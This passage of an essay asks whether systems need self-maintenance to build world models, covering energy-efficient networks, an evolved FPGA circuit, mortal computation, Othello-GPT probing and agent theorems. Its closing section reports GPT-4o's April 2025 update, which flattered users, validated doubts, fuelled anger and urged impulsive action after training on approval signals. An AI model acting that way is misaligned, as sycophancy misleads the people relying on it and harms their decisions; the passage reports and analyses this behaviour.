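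The penalty in a language model's pre-training is −ln *p*, so the engine's work equals kT times the difference between a constant and that penalty. Mathematically, the two are trained on the same score, but the engine receives its score as energy. The language model's score is a number that the training software uses to adjust the weights, and a correct prediction doesn't send any electricity back to the data centre.

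Even if a language model could collect this energy, it would be far too little to run the model. With 100,000 possible tokens, a perfect prediction would yield at most 11.5 kT, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A model that performed two operations with each of a trillion weights would use up to 16 joules per token, by Bhalachandra and colleagues' estimate for the A100. Real models use less, because their arithmetic is less precise and many use only some of their weights for each token, but they would have to use about 10²⁰ times less to run on the energy from their predictions.

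Boyd and colleagues' engine doesn't maintain itself either. In their illustration, the engine's work lifts a weight on a string, and the weight isn't used to repair the engine.

### Networks trained to save energy

Some neural networks learn to predict because they are under pressure to save energy. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) trained ten recurrent networks, whose units influence one another from one moment to the next. The networks were shown sequences of handwritten digits in numerical order, starting at any digit and returning to zero after nine. Each of the 784 pixels in an image drove one unit, and training could change only the connections between units.

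The only training objective was to bring the total input to each unit, positive or negative, as close to zero as possible. Ali and colleagues use the size of this input as a stand-in for the energy a brain spends on nerve signals and the connections between cells.

Suppose a bright pixel gives its unit an input of 0.8. If the other units have predicted this and sent −0.7, the total is 0.1 and the penalty is small. If the pixel turns out to be black, the total is −0.7 and the penalty is larger than it would have been without the prediction. Accurate predictions therefore lower the penalty, and the networks learned to predict the next image and cancel it. Certain units tracked where the network was in the sequence. When Ali and colleagues disabled those units, the predictions no longer improved as the sequence went on.

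Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, used photographs instead. Their network received one small patch of a scene after another, as an eye does when it moves around, and a signal giving how far the next movement would take it. It learned to predict the next patch and to keep track of where each patch was in the whole scene. Disabling the 22 of its 4,096 units that best indicated this position significantly increased its simulated energy use. Networks they trained to recognise objects, or to produce similar responses to patches from the same scene, were less efficient and did not keep track of position in this way. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, extended the approach to simulated neurons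 that communicate in brief pulses, as real ones do.

This is good evidence that a need to save energy can lead to a world model. But the energy was a number in the training objective, not the electricity the computer used. When a network had a high penalty, training changed its weights a little, as it would for any other penalty, and the network did not run short of power.

The inputs were also fixed because a network that could adjust them would have used less energy by ignoring the images altogether. Nortmann and colleagues likewise kept the input fixed so that their network couldn't save energy by shutting down. The dissipation result had the same gap, since a stone that doesn't respond to its surroundings wastes no energy on useless memory. Saving energy leads to prediction only if something else keeps the system receiving input. An animal has to keep sensing its surroundings because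 it would starve if it closed its eyes for good, but in these experiments the researchers kept the input going.

### Must a network predict to survive?

McCulloch (2025), in *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition*, defends a position contrary to screening off. He applies the free energy principle to artificial neural networks and concludes that "systems that learn are systems that survive." He argues that a network can keep its steady state only if it has a good predictive model. If its predictions keep failing, he argues, its internal states stop corresponding to causes outside it, and the boundary between the network and its environment breaks down.

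McCulloch built a network to demonstrate this. Its simulated neurons form blocks. As the network learns, it removes weak connections between blocks and grows new ones where they seem likely to reduce error. After he deleted 75% of these connections, the network regrew enough of them to bring its error down to 4.7 times its level before the deletion.

His experiments don't support the claim about survival, however. In one of them, he removed a step that adjusts the size of the learning signals. The altered network's error stayed at 1.0 over 100 training steps, while the complete version's fell to 0.12. By his argument, the altered network should have been losing its steady state, but it ran to the end and he recorded its score. In another experiment, learning a second task raised a network's error on the first by 8,745%. One further training step on the first task brought the error back to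 within 1.4% of its original level, which would have been impossible if the network had dissolved. A third network, learning to land a simulated spacecraft, succeeded in 92 of 427 attempts and kept running after every failure.

McCulloch could answer that the network's organisation, rather than the program, survives or fails. This has some merit, because poor predictions do affect which connections last. His network removes connections whose score falls below a threshold, and the threshold rises when the network's error is high. But the network does this only because he wrote a rule for it, and a different rule could have left every connection in place despite the same errors.

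He also mentions a bacterium swimming towards glucose. His argument is much more plausible for the bacterium, because it has to track the glucose to get its energy. His network gets its energy from the computer's power supply, whether its error is 1.0 or 0.12.

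## Circuits and computers whose behaviour depends on their particular hardware

The digital abstraction prevents a chip's physical quirks from affecting the computations it runs. Some machines lack this protection, so their behaviour depends on their particular hardware, much as an animal's behaviour depends on its body. Self-maintenance arguments might therefore apply better to such machines than to a language model.

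### A circuit that evolved on a chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson designed by evolutionary search. He ran it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire, using a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could perform any logical operation on two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits fixed the settings of all 100 cells.

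The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kHz from one of 10 kHz by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, which would have made this easy, and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, over 200,000 times as long.

The search started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones (five of each, in random order) and added up the output voltage during each tone. The score was

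score = (1/10) |k₁ Σ i₁ − k₂ Σ i₁₀|,

where Σ i₁ is the sum of the readings for the five 1 kHz tones and Σ i₁₀ is the sum for the five 10 kHz tones. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that simply copied its input would score zero.

The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by picking parents, favouring those with high scores, usually splicing two together, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

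In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whichever tone was playing. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input. By generation 2,800, only brief glitches remained, and the last disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the search at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which mattered. The circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. He suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. The chip's designers intended the cells to switch cleanly between two voltages, but the search could use anything the transistors happened to do.

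The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. The chip had been within about five degrees of 31 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

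Thompson suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same type, because no two chips are physically identical, but in this experiment he tried only a different area of the same chip. In the new area, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, while another circuit from the final generation scored within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the search found a circuit with a perfect score there.

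### The score decided which circuits survived

Thompson's circuit has a very simple world model in the broad sense, since its output shows which tone is playing. It acquired this model through selection, as strings that scored badly had fewer descendants and the computer soon replaced them.

The chip's physics determined how each circuit behaved, but not which circuits lasted. Thompson notes that no configuration could damage this chip, so even a useless circuit did it no harm. If he had told the computer to keep the worst circuits, the chip would have run those too.

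Depending on hardware can give a system information it has no use for, as the effect of temperature shows. Someone who knew how the circuit's responses shifted with temperature could use it as a crude thermometer, but for the circuit itself this sensitivity only caused mistakes. *Buchnera*'s response to heat, by contrast, helps the bacteria survive.

Thompson planned to address the problem by testing each circuit on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on all of them. Selection would then favour circuits that either compensated for temperature or did not depend on it. The experimenter's choice of test would therefore determine how much a circuit came to depend on one particular piece of hardware.

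### Hinton's proposal

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving up copyable weights to save energy, and called the result mortal computation. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his explanation that the learned weights would be useful only on one device, so the computation "dies with the hardware". Ordinary weights are immortal in the sense that another machine can run a copy of them.

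An analog chip saves energy by multiplying and adding in the same place that it stores the weights, while an ordinary computer has to fetch them from memory. In an analog chip, a weight can be the conductance of a component, meaning how easily current flows through it. The current through the component equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, and where wires meet, their currents add up. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) states that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic.

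Analog components never match exactly. Suppose a network needs to multiply a signal by 0.5, and the component on one device is 10% too strong. Training on that device gives a setting of about 0.455, since 0.455 × 1.1 is about 0.5. On a second device, whose component is 10% too weak, the same setting multiplies the signal by only about 0.41. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that engineers therefore have to train a network, or at least fine-tune it, on the device that will run it.

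A network that depends on its particular hardware is harder to train. The usual method, backpropagation, calculates how each weight contributed to the error. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) points out that this requires perfect knowledge of the calculation the network performed, which nobody has for a device with unknown quirks. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) quotes Hinton's view that mortal computation depends on finding a learning procedure that works without that knowledge.

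Ulmann and colleagues describe one candidate, equilibrium propagation. The circuit first settles into a state of minimum energy for a given input. It then settles again while a weak signal nudges its outputs towards the right answer. The difference between the squared voltages across a component in the two states determines how to change that component's weight. Because the same circuit runs both times, nobody needs an exact description of its imperfections.

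Neither Hinton's idea of a mortal computer nor Kleiner's more formal definition requires the computer to do anything to stay in existence. Kleiner calls a computation immortal if it can be built from a fixed set of reference operations, such as a processor's instructions, and mortal otherwise. Thompson's circuit seems to be mortal in this sense, because the chip's intended logical operations don't explain what the circuit does. The 1,800 bits that specify the circuit are easy to copy, but a copy may behave differently on different hardware.

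### Repairs that depend on accuracy

Analog weights can also drift while a device is in use, so Ulmann and colleagues expect that some devices will need periodic retraining or recalibration. In a digital model, error-correcting memory protects useful and useless weights equally well, but retraining an analog device corrects drift only when the drift affects the training objective. A weight that doesn't affect the objective can keep drifting, much as *Buchnera* can lose a gene it no longer needs.

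Accuracy therefore affects which parts of the model last, even though people still supply the power, choose the objective and do the retraining. If they retrained the device on wrong answers, the same procedure would preserve whatever weights produced those answers. They could also keep a digital record of the intended weights and adjust the components to match it, in which case the repair would again not depend on whether the weights were useful.

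### Ororbia and Friston's definition

Ororbia and Friston use the term "mortal computation" for something much more demanding. They think intelligent behaviour comes from a "primal impetus" to preserve one's identity in a changing environment. On their definition, a mortal computer must have:

1. a boundary (a Markov blanket) and an internal structure that acts as a model of its surroundings,
2. a set of states it has to keep to in order to persist, which lead it to seek resources,
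3. a form of homeostasis that keeps essential variables, such as its temperature or store of power, within limits,
4. processes of inference, learning and selection that lower free energy, and
5. hardware and software that engineers have designed together.

The fifth condition is the closest to Hinton's proposal. The second and third, which are about staying in existence, don't follow from it. A painting is lost if its canvas burns, and no copy is quite the same, but a painting does nothing to avoid fire. Likewise, the knowledge in an analog chip may be lost when the chip fails, even if the chip has no way to prevent the failure. *Physical Foundation Models*, which considers building large neural networks permanently into hardware, predicts that microscopic repairs would be practically impossible, though people could probably replace whole modules.

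Ororbia and Friston divide mortal computers into three classes. Homeostatic ones correct themselves when they move outside their limits, allostatic ones also act in advance to avoid doing so, and autopoietic ones also repair and replicate themselves. A machine could therefore be homeostatic even if someone else built it, powered it and replaced its broken parts. Their examples include living systems, such as fungi and clusters of frog cells, and Ashby's homeostat, an electromechanical device that tried new settings whenever its variables left their target range.

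Ororbia and Friston offer two reasons to expect a mortal computer to model its surroundings: the free energy principle and the good regulator theorem. Neither reason is stronger because the computer is mortal. The theorem applies to regulators of any kind and allows trivial models. The principle, as they acknowledge in a footnote, reverses their argument, because it starts from the fact that a thing persists rather than from a drive to persist. An engineer who wants a computer that needs to survive still has to build in that need.

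### Chips from 2025 and 2026

Several companies and laboratories have recently built chips that use physical processes more directly than ordinary computers do. Some are thermodynamic computers, which use the random thermal fluctuations that other computers guard against (Quanta Magazine, *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*).

A common building block is the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which fluctuates at random between two states. Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* (2026) reports building a p-bit on a silicon chip and controlling its average output with an input voltage. The company Extropic made a prototype chip, X0, in early 2025 and released a test board later that year. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* announces the Z1, a card with over four million p-bits, with early access in 2027. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claims that language-model-like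 networks designed for the Z1 could be over 100 times as energy-efficient on it as on graphics processors, but this is the company's own figure.

Another company, Normal Computing, has designed a thermodynamic chip, the CN101, to solve systems of linear equations and draw random samples. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) describes the AX100, an analog chip from the company Anatrix. The AX100 represents a matrix equation as a circuit and gives the answer when the circuit settles. This took under 100 nanoseconds in the company's tests.

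Many of the most impressive results come from simulations. Molecular Foundry (2026), a laboratory in Berkeley, reports that Whitelam and Casert trained a simulated thermodynamic computer to recognise 93% of handwritten digits in a standard test. *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (Whitelam, 2026) describes later simulations that came within 40% of the theoretical limit of efficiency without losing accuracy. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which such devices used as little as a millionth of a graphics processor's energy, but its own demonstrations also ran in software. A simulated device isn't mortal in Hinton's sense, since anyone can copy the simulation.

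Even a real thermodynamic computer may not be mortal in that sense. Extropic describes its circuits as sampling from probability distributions that a user can program. If two chips produce the same distributions from the same settings, a program can move between them even though each chip's individual results are random. Similarly, one fair coin can replace another without changing the odds, though the two give different sequences of heads and tails.

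These chips don't maintain themselves either. The Z1, for example, is meant to fit into an ordinary server, which would supply its power. Whitelam and Casert tuned their simulated computer with a genetic algorithm, so the pressure to recognise digits came from an outside score, as did the pressure to recognise tones in Thompson's experiment.

### Threads that dissolve without current

A device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the 1950s comes closer to having a stake in what it does. Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of solution and passed current between them. According to Ororbia and Friston, iron threads grew between the electrodes and carried the current more easily than the liquid did. Threads that carried no current dissolved. When the system received positive reinforcement, it grew structures that worked as sensors, and it became known as an "ear".

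Suppose an experimenter supplies current only when the threads respond correctly to a sound. Threads that stop responding correctly will then dissolve. These threads would last longer if they carried the right information, whereas Thompson's chip stays intact however badly its circuit performs. The threads would pass the scrambling test even though the experimenter supplied all their power.

The experimenter would also decide what the threads needed information about. They need electricity, but because it would depend on the sounds, they would be under pressure to distinguish sounds rather than to keep track of the power supply.

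## World models in Othello-GPT and in goal-directed agents

An experimenter could make Pask's threads dissolve when they respond wrongly, but a system can also acquire a world model when its errors have no consequences for it. The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a neural network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello.

### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which keep changing during the game.

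In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network with the same basic design as the GPT language models on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc was a "word". The network was given neither the board nor the rules, and was trained only to predict the next move. The larger of the two training sets contained 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network could not learn to play well from it.

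Even so, tracking the board would improve the network's score. If 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves, a network that tracks only which squares are empty can do no better than give each a probability of 1/30, for a penalty of ln 30, or about 3.4. A network that identifies the legal moves can give each of them 1/10, which lowers the penalty to about 2.3.

After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

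### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the network's internal activity. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity whether a given square is empty, black or white. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% on an untrained network. If the probe were powerful enough to compute the board from traces of the moves, it would have succeeded on the untrained network too.

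Linear probes, which only add up weighted network activity, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) attributes these errors to training the probes to label discs as black or white. The network instead represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe trained on those labels can identify the state of the board.

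A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board, Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe decoded a slightly different board, for example with the disc on E6 black instead of white. They had to repeat the change in successive layers, because later layers also draw on activity that still reflects the original board. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using its internal board to make them.

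This procedure resembles the scrambling test, but it worsened only the network's predictions. The network's file was intact, and Li and colleagues could run it again with the correct board. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's terms, Othello-GPT's information about the board is therefore not semantic, even though it is accurate and the network depends on it to choose moves.

The result seems to hold for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and they found similar features across the models.

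### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Other researchers have found networks that predict well but seem to have poor models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each listed as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The best network chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes looked little like Manhattan, and the networks performed badly when forced to take detours.

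Some of these failures may be due to the design of the networks and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did substantially better, while wider layers hardly helped. Its evaluation also left out trips that required longer planning than the training rides, because a network with a good map might still plan long routes badly.

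Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network trained on random routes and found a distinct pattern of activity for each of 4,516 intersections. For 99.6% of these, the pattern showed with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They also changed the network's activity to indicate that the taxi was at an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network produced, at least once, the turn that would complete the trip from there.

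The network also represented the streets, although less clearly. Beckmann and colleagues activated the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a legal turn, and checked which pattern grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases and was among the top five in 93.3%.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, this network makes illegal turns because its internal patterns for different intersections overlap. When the pattern for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the network may then output a turn that is legal only at the other intersection. Many of these mix-ups don't cause illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern or removed the interference, illegal turns became much less likely.

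The signal was weakest after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. Such positions made up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary rides like the training ones, but 5.4% in Vafa and colleagues' test, where the destination was typically 32 moves from the start instead of 9. Training did little to make the network track its position in situations it hardly ever encountered, much as selection does little to preserve *Buchnera*'s response to heat in aphids that live in cool places.

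Bad routes are therefore weak evidence that a network has a bad map. Some of the earlier study's findings may still hold, because Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on routes constructed in other ways, and those networks may have learned less about the streets.

### Orbits without a law of gravitation

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million sequences of orbital motion, and it accurately predicted where planets would go next. But when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed with the dataset. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb instead of Newtonian mechanics.

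The network still had a world model in the broad sense, because one could use its activity to predict the planets' positions. Kepler could also predict planetary positions before anyone had a law of gravitation. The training objective rewarded correct positions, so a collection of rules that produced them was good enough. What a network learns about the world depends on what its objective rewards, and it may not learn a deeper law if doing so would barely improve its score.

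### From games to text

Researchers can check Othello-GPT's internal board against the real one, square by square. They have no such complete record of the world that ordinary text describes, so the case for world models in large language models depends more on argument.

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) points out that predicting text involves several kinds of prediction about the world, because text describes actions and their consequences. To continue "she dropped the glass and it", a model has to predict the result of an action. To continue "the glass was in pieces because she", it has to infer the action from the result. To continue "to get into the locked car, she", it has to choose an action that serves a goal. Training penalizes errors in all three the same way, and a model of how glasses and cars behave would help with each.

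Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, compares training with evolution. Natural selection only favours organisms that reproduce, yet it has produced eyes and wings because these help organisms reproduce. Similarly, training that only reduces errors in predicting text might produce world models. In his example, a good model of the New York subway network would help a great deal in predicting what people write about it.

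This argument concerns what very good prediction over a wide range of text would require. The planet example shows that narrower success may require less. But neither Chalmers's argument nor Zhu's assumes that the language model has anything to lose.

### A theorem about competent agents

Those experiments show that training can produce world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model, however it was trained.

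Their setting is a controlled Markov process, which consists of

- a set of states that the environment can be in,
- a set of actions that the agent can take, and
- for each state *s* and action *a*, the probability P that the next state will be *s′*.

These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they never change. There are finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

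A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible chance of achieving a goal is 40%, an agent with δ = 0.5 has to achieve it at least 20% of the time.

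According to Theorem 1, anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof infers probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose a robot is about to press a worn switch 50 times, and each press turns on a light with probability P. The robot first chooses a goal by raising an arm. Raising the left arm commits it to getting the light to come on at most k times, and raising the right commits it to more than k times. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. With k = 0, a good agent will usually raise its right arm, and with k = 50 it has to raise its left, because the light can't come on more than 50 times. If P is 0.5, a perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 25, and 25/50 gives the right probability.

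The 50 presses correspond to a depth of 101: one step for raising an arm, then two for each press. For P = 0.5, the theorem guarantees an error of at most

√[2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (100 × 1)] ≈ 0.07

if the agent is perfect, and 0.1 if δ is 0.5. These limits are generous. In this example, an agent with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, so the estimate would be off by at most 0.04.

| Maximum depth of goals | Largest error, δ = 0 | Largest error, δ = 0.5 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
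|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The table uses P = 0.5 throughout. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs an accurate model to keep to that rate for goals a thousand steps deep. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, a perfect agent with a depth of 101 could have an error of up to 0.0045, more than four times P.

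The theorem is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, whose "model" can be a single action repeated in every situation. But it shows only that the agent's choices encode the probabilities, not where in the agent those probabilities are or whether the agent plans with them.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition. This suggests the result may apply to real systems, which do well at many tasks and fail completely at a few. The test is limited, though, because the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit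 model.

### Why one-step goals require so little

The theorem gives no useful limit for agents that have only one-step goals, which they must achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that a better proof would not change this, because an agent can be perfect at such goals while its choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons to open a door, and it presses the left one. Its choice shows at most which button is better. The left button might work 90% of the time and the right one 10%, or the figures might be 51% and 49%. If both buttons are equally likely to work, either choice is optimal, whatever that likelihood is. With longer goals, the robot has to weigh repeated successes against repeated failures, so its choices depend on the actual probabilities.

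Theorem 2 doesn't show that a language model can do without accurate probabilities, even though the model predicts one token at a time. The model's training objective scores the probability it gives to each token, whereas the robot only has to choose the better button. A model that gives a probability of 0.51 to something that happens 90% of the time gets a higher average penalty than one that gives it 0.9.

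### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that never acts at random and always sees the state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that chooses at random gives less away. If it tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise, it still has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices carry no information about the switch. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. For m presses, the error is then at most

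√[2P(1 − P)L/m] + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

With P = 0.5, 50 presses and δ = 0, this comes to about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough, each a choice between only two sequences.

The same limit holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks identical to the agent and it never knows where it is. This is because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the switch and press it 50 times without noticing. The agent needs knowledge only for the first step, when it decides which outcome is more likely. The theorem doesn't explain how such an agent could have acquired that knowledge, and Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

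It also matters that the goals concern the true states of the environment. If they concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the agent can achieve them perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Similarly, training may put a chatbot under less pressure to model the world when developers reward answers that look right to a rater than when they check the answers against the facts.

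### What the theorem assumes about survival

Richens et al. and Cifuentes argue that an agent needs a world model because it has to succeed at many different goals. Their arguments don't assume that the agent needs energy, repairs itself or can cease to exist, and it doesn't matter who set the goals or who supplies the agent's electricity.

Richens and colleagues mention survival only in passing, when they suggest that a risk of death might force an animal to succeed at its first attempt. But their theorem assumes that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Death is a state the agent cannot leave, so the theorem doesn't cover environments in which the agent can die.

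*E. coli* fits the theorem poorly for another reason. It maintains itself, but nobody can give it a sequence of goals, and the few things it does well don't add up to general competence. An AI agent that carries out long and varied instructions comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, although the real world is neither finite nor unchanging. Self-maintenance arguments would suggest the reverse, that the bacterium is the stronger candidate for having a world model.

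### The objection from life-sustaining action

Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek, Clark and Friston objected in 2024 that the models learned by generative AI are passive. They argue that an organism uses its model to control the interactions that keep it alive, so the model has to predict how the organism's actions will affect what it senses. The organism also continually tests its model by acting. They think this gives organisms a grounding in the world that is essential for genuine understanding and that passively trained systems lack.

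The self-maintenance argument combines acting with staying alive, but a system can act without having to keep itself alive. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment acted in an environment, but their survival did not depend on what they did. If the benefit comes from testing a model by acting, a system that others maintain can have it too.

Passive training can also teach a network the effects of actions if the training data include them. The taxi network never chose a route during training, yet it learned which intersection follows from each turn. The turns were random, which may have helped. Medical researchers similarly assign treatments at random so that differences in the results reflect the treatment and not the reasons for choosing it. Much ordinary text is less helpful, since people usually have reasons for what they do and don't write down everything that affects the outcome.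 Pezzulo and colleagues therefore have a good point about what passive data can leave out, but self-maintenance wouldn't supply the missing data.

Their claim about understanding is harder to assess. One reply draws on a theory of biological functions. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but their function is to pump blood, because natural selection preserved them for doing that. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can similarly give a language model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. Fine-tuning on people's preferences may do this, and in limited domains pre-training may be enough.

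Othello-GPT seems a good candidate for a system that can misrepresent its world without having to maintain itself. Training strengthened its internal representation of the board because tracking the discs improved its predictions. If its activity indicates a black disc on E6 when the disc is white, one can say that this state has failed at its function, whether or not the network is at risk.

Patrick Butlin draws the line more narrowly. He has argued that a model which performs only linguistic tasks can't represent the concrete objects that language describes, whereas a chatbot might, if its tasks concern the world outside the text. The difference again depends on what developers train a system to do. (Selection after training, when developers decide which models to keep, might add further functions.)

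Enactivists would probably answer that the standard of correctness here still comes from the trainers, who chose the objective, and not from the network. The disagreement is about whether meaning requires a system to have a stake in being right, which probing the network cannot settle.

Whether a predictive model exists is a separate question, which probes and interventions can settle. Someone who thinks Othello-GPT understands nothing about Othello can still read the state of a square from its internal activity with about 98% accuracy.

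## The withdrawal and retirement of GPT-4o: selection by developers and users

Othello-GPT's file would have stayed on its disk however badly the network tracked the board, but the company that runs a commercial language model monitors how it performs and can take it out of service. OpenAI did this three times with GPT-4o, long the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew an update in April 2025, removed the model in August 2025 but soon brought it back, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

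### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made its updates. Engineers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on good answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response is scored on a set of reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. Engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one candidate.

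The April candidate had a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

The candidate did well in OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real customers, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and launched it.

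The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised its users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, attributed the behaviour to too much weight on short-term feedback. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

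None of this shows that the updated model contained less information about the world. A model that praises a hopeless business plan may still contain all the information needed to predict that the plan will fail. Rewarding a model for winning approval changes its outputs but can leave that information intact.

Rewarding a language model for users' approval could also make it useful for the model to know what a particular person wants to hear. It is unclear how much of this knowledge flattery requires. If everyone enjoys being told that their idea is brilliant, the model can say so to everyone without knowing anything else about them. Modelling individual users helps only when they want to hear different things.

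### Removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes the release notes and describes how unhappy many users were. According to Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, some had treated the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, denied that cost was the reason and said the aim was a simpler product.

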